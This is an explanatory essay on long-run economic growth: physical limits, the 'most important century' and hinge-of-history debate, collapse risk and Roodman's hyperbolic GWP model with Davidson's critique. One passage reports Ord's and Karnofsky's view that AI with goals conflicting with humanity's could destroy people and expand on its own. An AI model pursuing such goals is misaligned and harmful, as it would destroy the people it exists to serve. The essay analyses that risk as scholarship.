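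The historical record doesn't settle whether output can grow without more energy, because world energy use grew throughout. Output has grown faster than energy use, which economists call relative decoupling. For Murphy's critics to be right, output must keep growing while energy use stays flat or falls. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland, where much of the apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad, and another study that found that using energy more efficiently leads people to use more of it.

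Part of the disagreement is about what counts as growth. Murphy accepts that innovation and "qualitative" improvement could continue after growth ends. But economists count better quality as higher real output, so GDP could still grow in a world with constant energy use if medicine, software and art kept improving.

The dispute mainly affects when growth would end. Murphy expects it to end well within a century after physical resources stop expanding. If he is wrong about substitution, growth could continue until it reached the limit of what people can value, which might be thousands of years later.

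## What a distant limit implies for this century

If value has any ceiling, even one thousands of years away, growth at today's rate has to end. Karnofsky lists three ways this could happen, though he adds that something else may happen instead. In stagnation, the economy approaches its maximum size and growth more or less stops. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year or faster, and then reaches the limits within about 250 years. In a collapse, a global catastrophe wipes out humanity or does so much damage that growth never returns to today's rate.

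Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over the long run of history. That reason is based entirely on the historical record, not on the limit to growth.

### Other ways for 2% growth to end

Explosion, stagnation and collapse can follow one another, because an explosion can't last and has to end in one of the other two. Stagnating now and stagnating after an explosion differ in how large the economy is when growth stops and how soon it reaches that size.

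The list also leaves out futures in which the economy keeps growing forever, but at an ever lower percentage rate. For example, output might grow with the cube of time, as the volume of settled space would at first if settlers spread outward at the speed of light. Starting from 2% a year, growth would fall to 1% after 150 years and to 0.04% after 8,200, by which time the economy would be about 170,000 times its present size. It would need another 2,200 years to double. This economy would be stagnant by its growth rate, but it would have no maximum size. Karnofsky expects people in a stagnant economy to be preoccupied with dividing up what they already have, and that need not be true here.

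Civilisation could also collapse and recover many times. Three centuries of 2% growth make an economy 380 times larger. If a disaster then reversed all that growth, the cycle could repeat again and again without bringing the economy near a physical limit. These collapses wouldn't count as collapse in Karnofsky's sense because they wouldn't be permanent, although one of the projections on his chart zigzags this way.

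A broader definition could cover both cases, for instance by counting any lasting fall in the growth rate as stagnation, but then the argument would show only that growth will change somehow.

### The 80 fastest-growing centuries

Karnofsky also concludes from the limit that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. His bound leaves room for 234 more doublings of the world economy. A century of 2% growth uses nearly three of them, so there can be at most about 82 such centuries.

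The number of centuries that can grow as fast as this one depends mainly on this century's growth rate. If growth averages 1%, there is room for 163 such centuries, and if it averages 3%, there is room for 55. Repeated collapse is a serious problem for the claim that this number is limited, since the economy can repeat every doubling that a disaster reverses. Karnofsky mentions this exception in a footnote.

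At most 82 centuries can have 2% growth, and if growth fades after 2100, very few will ever match this one. That would make the present very unusual for a species that could last millions of years. But 8,200 years is longer than recorded history, and a person living in the year 5000 who still sees 2% growth could make the same claim about their own time.

### Why the limit sets no date

Growth could slow so gradually that nobody alive today would notice. Suppose the growth rate decays exponentially:

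*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ × e^(−*t*/τ)

Here *g*₀ is today's rate, continuously compounded, and τ is 8,200 years. Adding up the growth rate over the whole future gives *g*₀ × τ, the same as 8,200 years of steady growth at today's rate. The economy would approach 3.3×10^70 times its present size without exceeding it. Yet in 75 years it would still be growing by 1.98% a year, and the growth rate would take about 5,700 years to halve.

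The same formula works for Murphy's nearer limits on energy use, adjusted here to 2% growth. These limits apply to economic output only if output and energy use grow together.

| Limit | Years of steady 2% growth to reach it | Growth rate in 75 years, with smooth decay | Economy in 75 years, compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat on Earth | 460 | 1.70% | 11% smaller |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,550 | 1.90% | 3.5% smaller |
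| Karnofsky's atom bound | 8,200 | 1.98% | 0.7% smaller |

Only the first of these slowdowns would be easy to see in economic statistics by 2100. The atom bound limits the total amount of growth but not its timing, so it is equally compatible with growth that stops in 2050 and with growth that jumps to 30% and reaches the limit within centuries.

Two estimates of the chance that growth ends in the next 75 years differ by a factor of thirty, and neither uses any information about what makes economies grow. If the end of 2% growth is equally likely to come at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance that it comes in the next 75 is 0.9%. Gott's method, which Naudé used for industrial civilisation, instead assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of whatever is being studied. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted about 200 years, so under that assumption the chance that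 it ends within 75 years is 27%.

The limit shows that present growth is temporary, so two centuries of steady growth are no reason to expect 2% growth in the year 12000. A forecast that growth will change radically at some point needs no special defence. But steady growth is still a reasonable starting assumption for the next few decades, and a forecast that the change will come this century needs evidence beyond the limit itself.

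### Is this the most important century?

Karnofsky makes a much stronger claim in a Cold Takes post on the burden of proof, putting the probability that this is the most important century, under one definition or another, at 15–30%. He gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the first two estimates gives 33% and multiplying all three gives 17%, which are roughly the ends of his range.

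The idea is older than the AI forecasts. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", without arguing for it at length. The best-known case against it is *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020). MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live.

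His main argument starts from a low prior probability, which is the probability before considering specific evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

Raising the claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that for a medical trial with a just-significant result, that ratio is typically about three. The arguments about AI and other future technologies are informal, and he doesn't see how they could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

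He also thinks people easily overrate their own times. Over two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states, saying, "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." MacAskill's earlier version of the essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quantifies this. Suppose one ordinary century in a hundred looks like the hinge of history to the people living in it. Then seeing that our century looks special should make us think it at most about a hundred times more likely to be the hinge, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

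#### What fast growth adds

MacAskill considers rapid economic and technological progress the best argument on the other side. If inventions such as AI or new weapons decide humanity's future, people are more likely to come across the decisive ones when technology is advancing quickly. Anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. But those years span a hundred centuries, and fast growth is not a reason to favor this century over the others.

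Karnofsky agrees that most centuries can't be the most important. If humanity's future is as long as its past, he puts the prior probability that this century is the most important at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, depending on when one starts counting humans. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. But he argues that the present isn't a random draw, because people who expect such a long future must also think they live extremely early in it. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity will launch a civilisation across the galaxy within the next hundred centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one.

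MacAskill and Karnofsky disagree less about the prior than it seems. Spreading MacAskill's 10% over a hundred centuries also gives 1 in 1,000 for each. After considering growth and other general features of the present, MacAskill put his credence at between 0.1% and 1% in his 2019 post, though he called the range made-up and unstable. Karnofsky admits that his figures are still about a hundred times higher than his prior. Evidence that this century is special, above all evidence about AI, has to account for that whole gap. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 175, which is a lot to expect from forecasts but far less than a factor of ten million.

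In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky tries to weaken the feeling that such claims are too strange to believe. He imagines that progress stagnates and civilisations fall and rise for 100,000 years before anyone settles the galaxy. On a chart of the galaxy's history, this future would differ from his own forecast by less than a pixel, and people alive today would still be among the earliest who will ever live. Only someone confident that humanity will never spread through the galaxy can avoid that conclusion. Karnofsky puts the chance that it never will at more than 50%, but thinks it would be odd to be nearly certain. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the present era must be ordinary. But it doesn't support claims about this century in particular, and Karnofsky concedes that a delay of 100,000 years would remove much of the urgency.

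#### Objections to the prior

Another reply concerns how to calculate the prior when nobody knows how long humanity will last. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast future population. But people who think this is a critical time usually think so because they fear humanity won't survive it. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over all the possibilities. That can be far larger than 1 divided by the average *N*, because the cases where humanity ends soon account for most of the average of 1/*N* but barely affect the average *N*.

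Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That alone makes the prior at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. The effect is stronger for centuries. If there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most important of those remaining, since there would be no others. But this is a rather empty way of being important. MacAskill replies that he is asking about the combined claim that people today are exceptionally influential and that a vast future follows, which people who hope to safeguard that future need to believe.

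Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, proposed a prior that gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill objects that this prior depends heavily on which group of people one counts, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. He prefers to start from equal chances and treat being early as evidence.

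MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the prior. People in 1600 knew nothing of modern science or of most threats to humanity's survival, and many of their moral beliefs now seem terrible, so they would have done more good by passing their money to later generations. Since knowledge is still improving, he expects people in the future to be more influential than people today. Mogensen replies that this shows mainly that the present is more influential than the past, and gives little evidence about whether earlier periods followed the same trend. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending.

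Demanding overwhelming evidence also has a practical drawback. As Karnofsky argues in *AI Timelines*, someone who dismisses every claim of this kind until a large field of experts agrees will almost certainly be late to notice a true one. This is a reason to investigate the claim and perhaps to act on it, but it doesn't make the claim more probable.

### How likely is collapse?

Karnofsky's definition makes collapse hard to recognise. A disaster that destroyed half the world economy would count only if growth never returned to today's rate, and the survivors couldn't know whether it would. Oddly, the definition would also count a disaster as a collapse if people rebuilt everything they had lost but the economy never again grew by more than 0.5% a year.

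The best-known estimate of the danger, from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. Existential risk covers a different set of outcomes, including human extinction and other permanent disasters, such as a totalitarian government that never ends. According to MacAskill, almost two-thirds of Ord's total comes from AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs.

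Such an AI might not cause an economic collapse. Karnofsky notes that after destroying humanity, it could build its own technology and spread through the galaxy. This would be the worst possible outcome for people, but output might grow explosively. Without AI, Ord's one-in-six estimate falls to about 6%, and some of that covers disasters that wouldn't end growth. So someone could accept all of Ord's estimates without thinking an economic collapse this century is likely.

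Ord's figures are judgments, because there is no record of past extinctions of technological species from which to calculate a rate. Natural risks are easier to estimate. MacAskill puts the risk of a major asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million a year, and astronomers have already found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across. Karnofsky, drawing on Ord's book, lists the serious dangers as climate change, nuclear war, pandemics (especially from engineered diseases) and AI, and considers them very hard to quantify. Output might also collapse without a disaster, as in one run of Roodman's model, where it falls because production uses up natural resources.

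### Could civilisation recover?

MacAskill thinks an asteroid impact that destroyed advanced civilisation would be more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone, and that the survivors would very probably rebuild. People invented farming independently in several places within a short period, which suggests that it isn't especially hard to invent. Moving from farming to industry took only thousands of years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts around half a million years. Growth was slow during the farming era, but it continued and seems to have accelerated.

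The evidence for the second step is weaker than for the first. Several societies invented farming separately, but the Industrial Revolution began in one place and spread from there, so we have only one example of how long it takes to industrialise. Survivors would also face different conditions. They might have books, tools and scrap metal from the old civilisation, but the climate might be damaged, and the easiest mineral deposits would be gone.

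Fuel may be less of an obstacle to recovering from a major catastrophe than it seems. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States has 1.2 billion tons of recoverable coal, which MacAskill says is more than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830. But the comparison stops in 1830, when most of the world had yet to industrialise. MacAskill also says in the same essay that researchers have a very poor understanding of how likely civilisation would be to make such a recovery.

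If recovery is as likely as he thinks, most disasters short of extinction would only delay growth. A delay of ten thousand years would be unimaginably bad for the people who lived through it, but it would not change the long-run limit.

We can learn very little about any of this from the growth record. World output has never collapsed permanently in the twelve thousand years that Roodman's series covers, but if it had ended in extinction, nobody would be here to study the series, so survivors will find an unbroken record however likely extinction was. Most of the record also comes from before the dangers that worry Ord. As Mogensen explains, Ord thinks human-made threats to survival first exceeded natural ones with the invention of nuclear weapons.

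That leaves about eighty years of relevant experience, which is too short to tell a moderate risk from a very high one. If the risk of a permanent catastrophe had been 1% a year since 1945, the chance of surviving until today would have been 44%. At Ord's rate of one in six per century, it would have been 86%. Survival so far wouldn't be surprising in either case, but the chance of catastrophe over the next 75 years is 53% at the first rate and 13% at the second.

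## The record since 10,000 BCE: Roodman's model

Physical limits don't show when 2% growth will end, but if growth has followed a regular curve for thousands of years, extending that curve might. Roodman has made the most thorough attempt to do this with economic output, building on two earlier studies of population.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they began from a difference between people and other animals. In most species growth slows as numbers rise, because individuals compete for food and space. People can communicate, so they can also combine their efforts, and a larger population may cope with nature better than a smaller one. The engineers therefore let the growth rate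 rise with population, *N*:

growth rate of *N* = *a* × *N*^(1/*k*)

They fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of *k* was 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. The resulting curve is

*N* = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

and the estimates typically lie within about 7% of it. As the year approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and *N* goes to infinity. The decimal falls in mid-November, hence the date. But the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming a day was evidently a joke.

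They were more serious about birth rates, which they proposed cutting by about half to hold the population constant. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone until people ran out of room. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still larger than the formula predicted in 1994. By 2019, the formula gave three times the true figure.

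### Kremer's explanation

The economist Michael Kremer gave the pattern a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, people produce output from technology, *A*, and a fixed amount of land:

output = *A* × *p*^α

Here *p* is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore stays at subsistence, and better technology only increases the population. The growth rate of population equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. If 1 − α is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

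More people also produce more technology. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so an invention benefits a large population as easily as a small one. Technology then grows at a rate *g* × *p*, where *g* measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of *p* = [*g* / (1 − α)] × *p*

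This is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of exactly 1.

Kremer tested it on population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster (standard error 0.03). Starting in 200 BCE instead changes the figure only to 0.54, so the result doesn't depend much on the oldest and least certain estimates. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03, or 1.22 without the last two decades.

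But something other than population might have sped up growth, and Kremer concedes that some exponential functions of the calendar date would fit the record about as well as population does. To separate the two explanations, he compared regions that lost contact around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges. If technology advances faster where there are more people, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans reached the Americas.

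| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density calculated from Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the population died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order.

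That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because five regions that differ in size also differ in climate, crops and much else. The model also fits the Americas poorly, as their estimated population density in 1500 is six times the calculated one. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needs an effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as the one he found in the historical data for the whole world. His test supports a link between population and invention but provides little evidence of how strong the link is.

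Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth should stop accelerating. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and richer people have fewer children. Population growth then slows without famine or disaster.

### How Roodman built his series

Roodman applied the same idea to output, which he considers a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) sets out the work in full. Roodman posted it to the research archive arXiv only in May 2026, but it is dated 15 June 2020 and uses data up to 2019, so it does not account for the pandemic or recent progress in AI.

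Roodman intended the model as an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of this one. The details suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman wanted to know how surprising a departure from that would be, given how often growth has changed before. He doesn't claim that the outside view should take precedence.

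Roodman calculates his figure for each year by multiplying population by output per person. For 10,000 BCE he uses $400 a person, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a year's subsistence. Until 1400 the population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who used censuses where they existed and archaeological evidence for the rest. After that Roodman uses Maddison's estimates, then United Nations figures for the final years.

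The estimates of output per person rest on much less evidence. Before 1500, Roodman has Maddison's estimates for only two years, 1 CE and 1000 CE. He fills the gaps by assuming that output per person rose and fell in proportion to population. Output per person rises by only 17% between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, so nearly all the growth in output over that period comes from the population estimates. The assumption can fail over shorter periods. In Roodman's series, output per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

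| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 | 0.06% |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.13% |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.31% |
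| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1960 | 3,042 | 2,764 | 8,407 | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.7% |

Growth speeds up in every row except the one for the first millennium CE. Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones when he fits the model. He bases this on other researchers' judgment that estimates for 10,000 BCE could be off by 100% and those for 2000 CE by 1%.

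### Why the equation reaches infinity

The core of the model is one equation:

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is GWP and *s* is a constant. The exponent *B*, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential. Any value above 0 produces hyperbolic growth. For example, when *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles.

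To see when the economy becomes infinite, it helps to track a different quantity, *X* = *Y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as output grows. When *Y* grows at a rate of *s* × *Y*^*B*, *X* shrinks at a percentage rate *B* times as large. The amount by which *X* falls each year is therefore

*B* × *s* × *Y*^*B* × *Y*^(−*B*) = *B* × *s*

The *Y* terms cancel, so *X* falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, and has to reach zero. When *X* is zero, *Y* is infinite. The wait is the starting value of *X* divided by *B* × *s*. Since today's growth rate *g* equals *s* × *Y*^*B*, this simplifies to

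years to infinity = 1 / (*B* × *g*)

The imaginary economy whose doublings each took half as long as the last has a *B* of 1 and an initial growth rate of 1.43%. The formula gives a time to infinity of 1/0.0143, or 70 years, which matches the sum of its doubling times. With the same initial growth rate and a *B* of 0.5, the economy would take 140 years to reach infinity.

### Adding shocks

Real history doesn't follow a smooth curve, so Roodman adds two terms:

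growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B* + δ + random shocks

The constant δ is usually negative and stands for depreciation, as buildings decay and people forget skills. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last because the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, output is higher and grows faster from then on.

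Kremer's statistical method didn't allow for this. He compared growth over each interval with population at its start, and treated any growth the equation didn't explain as a separate random error. But a shock early in a long interval changes growth for the rest of it, so errors compound differently over the 5,000 years between Roodman's first two observations than over ten years.

Roodman instead uses stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics for processes with random shocks at every instant. Given output at one date, he can calculate how likely each level of output is at any later date. He then estimates *s*, *B*, δ and the size of the shocks by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded history most probable.

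Using *X* makes the calculation manageable because, if the shocks have the right mathematical form, *X* follows a process that economists use in finance and its probabilities have an exact formula. Roodman tested the method on simulated histories in which he had set *B* to 0.552. His estimates of *B* had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

The drawback is that the size of the shocks must depend on *B* and output in a fixed way. Roodman warns that this may misrepresent how random history has been, and it does seem to exaggerate present-day shocks. At the 2019 level of output, his fitted values imply that shocks move annual growth by about 10 percentage points in a typical year, but world growth has been far steadier since 1950.

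### The estimates

Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. He also fitted a model of steady exponential growth with random shocks, and the data clearly reject it as a description of the whole period. That test doesn't rule out growth that accelerated for thousands of years and then became steady.

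Roodman ran the fitted model 10,000 times from the starting point in 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. He had fitted the model to the same history, which makes the match less impressive. The simulations vary widely. In one set of twenty, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one history and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. The median explosion date is 1527 CE.

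Starting from actual output in 2019 narrows the range greatly. The median year of explosion becomes 2047, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 years either side. That interval reflects uncertainty in estimating the median, assuming the equation is right. On the smooth version of the curve, GWP growth passes the 30%-a-year threshold for explosive growth around 2040. GWP reaches about $31 quadrillion, more than 400 times its 2019 level, at the start of 2046.

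The simple formula gives a later date, about 2071. GWP grew by about 3.5% a year in the 2010s, and with that starting rate and *B* at 0.55, GWP reaches infinity 52 years after 2019. The dates differ because Roodman's fitted values imply that an economy the size of 2019's should already be growing by about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. The 2047 date is therefore right only if growth soon returns to the fitted curve.

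Roodman also calculates the probability that output never explodes, starting from 2019, as about 10^−69. This figure depends on the model allowing only two outcomes, in which output either explodes or decays towards zero. Output decays only if it falls so low that depreciation outweighs new growth, which Roodman estimates would happen at about $69 million a year for the whole world. The probability is therefore roughly the chance that random shocks shrink the world economy a millionfold. Growth that stays at 3% isn't a possible outcome, so the model can't estimate how likely it is.

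### Other start dates and other series

Roodman says he mildly prefers these estimates. His start date and the spacing of his observations after 1950 both affect the answer. He starts in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are especially speculative, and because language, which probably appeared 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. After 1950 he uses roughly one observation a decade, although yearly figures exist, because booms and recessions tend to reverse within a few years. In yearly data, these reversals could make growth seem to depend less on the size of the economy than it does.

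| Data | *B* (standard error) | Median year of infinity, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |
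| World output per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 |
| French output per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 |

In all four GWP fits, output reaches infinity this century. The fits differ much more in what they imply about the past. Fitted to all the data since 1 million BCE, the model implies that early humans had a 98% chance of never taking off. In 99 simulated histories from that date, output exploded in one and decayed in the other 98. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been very lucky, and only a lucky species would be around to do the calculation. Or the model may leave out something important, which he thinks it surely does. Because it has only one variable, it can't reproduce the balance between income and population that kept Kremer's societies near subsistence for so long.

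Errors in the early figures have little effect on the median year. When Roodman cut the 10,000 BCE figure by 63% and later figures by progressively less, the median year moved to 2050. When he raised the same figures, the earliest by a factor of 2.7, it moved to 2043. He also tried the economist Brad De Long's GWP series, which ends in 2000. The median year was 2022 with De Long's series and 2031 with his own series cut off at the same date.

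The population series gives nearly the same *B* as GWP, about half of Kremer's estimate. But population growth has slowed so much since the 1960s that the median year of infinity moves to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

The test on French output per person is the most relevant to this century. Roodman uses France to represent the economic frontier because it was fairly close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has unusually good records. From 1280 onwards, these include wages and prices from sources such as the building accounts of Chartres Cathedral. French output per person rose by only 27% between 1300 and 1820, then about twentyfold by 2019. The model can't fit such a sudden change. When it starts from 10,000 BCE, French output per person becomes infinite by about 6700 BCE in the median simulation. The same thing happens with world output per person, so the dates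 of 2028 and 2065 in the table deserve little weight.

Roodman had expected the model to fit these series less well, because a society can invest part of its output in producing more output but can't invest output per person in the same way. Still, the failure limits what we can conclude from his main result. GWP growth was mostly population growth until about 1800, and population growth is now slowing. For GWP to keep accelerating, output per person must grow much faster than it does now, and this model can't reliably predict whether it will.

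### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He follows Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had fitted similar curves to population and output. They argue that when a model reaches infinity, the real system is heading for a change of regime, in which something the model could safely ignore starts to matter.

He suggests three such things. The first is that real inventions take time to adopt, but in the equation every improvement spreads instantly and begins producing further improvements. Delays would keep output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous. The second is that people change their behaviour as circumstances change, whereas the model keeps *s* and *B* fixed forever. The third is the supply of energy and natural resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in one run of his model.

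Roodman concludes that the projections indicate a direction but not an endpoint. Output may rise enormously, collapse, or do one and then the other. He most doubts the outcome that growth economists usually assume, a steady rate of growth that continues indefinitely. He opens the paper with a remark by Robert Solow, who helped found modern growth theory, that the steady state "may be a dangerous place for [the theory of growth] to end".

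Part of this instability comes from the equation itself. If *B* is constant and above zero, output has to explode or decay, whatever *B*'s exact value. Roodman makes a similar complaint about standard growth models, which produce steady growth because economists assume it. The data support a positive *B* over the full twelve thousand years, with an estimate eleven standard errors above zero. But it is an assumption that *B* has kept the same value since the Industrial Revolution and will keep it for another thirty years.

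## Tests of the long record, and other ways to read it

Roodman's curve follows twelve thousand years of output closely, but he fitted it to those same years. He also ran a harder test, hiding later data from the model to see how well it predicted them. For 1820, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated many possible histories from then on, and checked where the real economy of 1820 fell among them. He did this for fourteen dates from 1600 to 2019.

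If the model is right, the real values should be spread evenly across the percentiles of its simulations, in no particular order. Output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the fast growth before 1820. In a series of fourteen, three values in a row would be that high by chance only about 1% of the time. But all four values since 1990 were lower than the model predicted. In his technical paper, Roodman dates the shortfall from 1960.

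He tested whether the great economic revolutions were real breaks or random fluctuations around one long trend. The test suggests that growth in the 19th century did break with the past, even though the revolutions look like small fluctuations on his charts. It also suggests that growth since then has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

The forecast date has also moved later. With data ending in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 31 years away, and with data through 2019 it was still 28 years away.

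### Davidson's critique: the growth rate in 2020

Davidson's critique starts from the model's median prediction of 7% growth in 2020, when world growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years. The prediction doesn't reflect this slower growth because the model uses the size of the economy but not its recent growth rate.

This error has a large effect on the forecast. In the smooth version of Roodman's equation, the growth rate *g* itself grows at a rate of *B* × *g*. It follows that 1/*g* falls by *B* every year, so

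years until growth reaches 30% = (1/*g* − 1/0.30) / *B*

With *B* at 0.55, the starting rate makes a difference of 65 years:

| Growth in 2020 | Where the figure comes from | Years until 30% growth | Date by the formula | Date in Davidson's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Roodman's model | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | World growth over the previous 20 years | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | Frontier growth | 85 | 2105 | about 2110 |

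Davidson's dates are medians from simulations with random shocks, so they differ a little from the dates the formula gives. For the last row, he made growth start at 2% by multiplying the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step. Another way of making growth start at 2% gave dates between 2120 and 2140.

Halving the starting rate more than doubles the wait for explosive growth, because the growth rate rises slowly at first. Going from 2% to 7% takes 65 years, and going from 7% to 30% takes only 20. Roodman's model starts at about 7%, roughly halfway from 2% to explosive growth when measured in doublings of the growth rate, so it leaves out the 65 years that the first half takes.

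Davidson gives his adjusted versions more weight than the original, but he doesn't claim they are better models, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. The 3.5% version uses growth in total world output, which is also what Roodman's model describes. The 2% figure suits a future in which poor countries have caught up and population has stopped growing. The 3.5% version still predicts explosive growth this century, though later than the original does.

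He has another objection to using the curve to predict when transformative AI will arrive. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, and this feedback stopped working when birth rates fell. AI workers might restore it. But Roodman's equation assumes the feedback is already operating, so we can't use it to predict when AI will restore that feedback.

### The years since 2019

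Roodman's data end in 2019, so later years can test the curve fitted to them. The curve implies growth rising from 7% in 2020 to 9.1% in 2026. The economy would then be 61% larger in 2026 than in 2020, which requires average growth of 8.3% a year.

The International Monetary Fund puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026. Six years at 3.5% would make the economy 23% larger. The pandemic complicates the comparison, because output fell in 2020 and rebounded in 2021. But with 3.5% growth in the other five years, output would have had to grow 36% in 2021 to reach the curve.

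This miss isn't very surprising under the model, whose random shocks would leave output this far below the curve about one time in seven. But those shocks are implausibly large for the present-day economy, and the new shortfall follows four others.

AI Impacts likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long trend. A commenter on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* suggests that the growth rate may already have peaked. Since 1965, the world economy has doubled three times, while its growth has slowed from about 6% a year to about 3.5%. With Roodman's *B* of 0.55, that eightfold expansion should have roughly tripled the growth rate.

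Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. His series shows slower growth in the first millennium CE. That slowdown lasted many more years than the present one, but output didn't even double during it. Whether the present slowdown is unprecedented therefore depends on whether we measure its length in years or in doublings of output, and in Roodman's model doublings are what matter.

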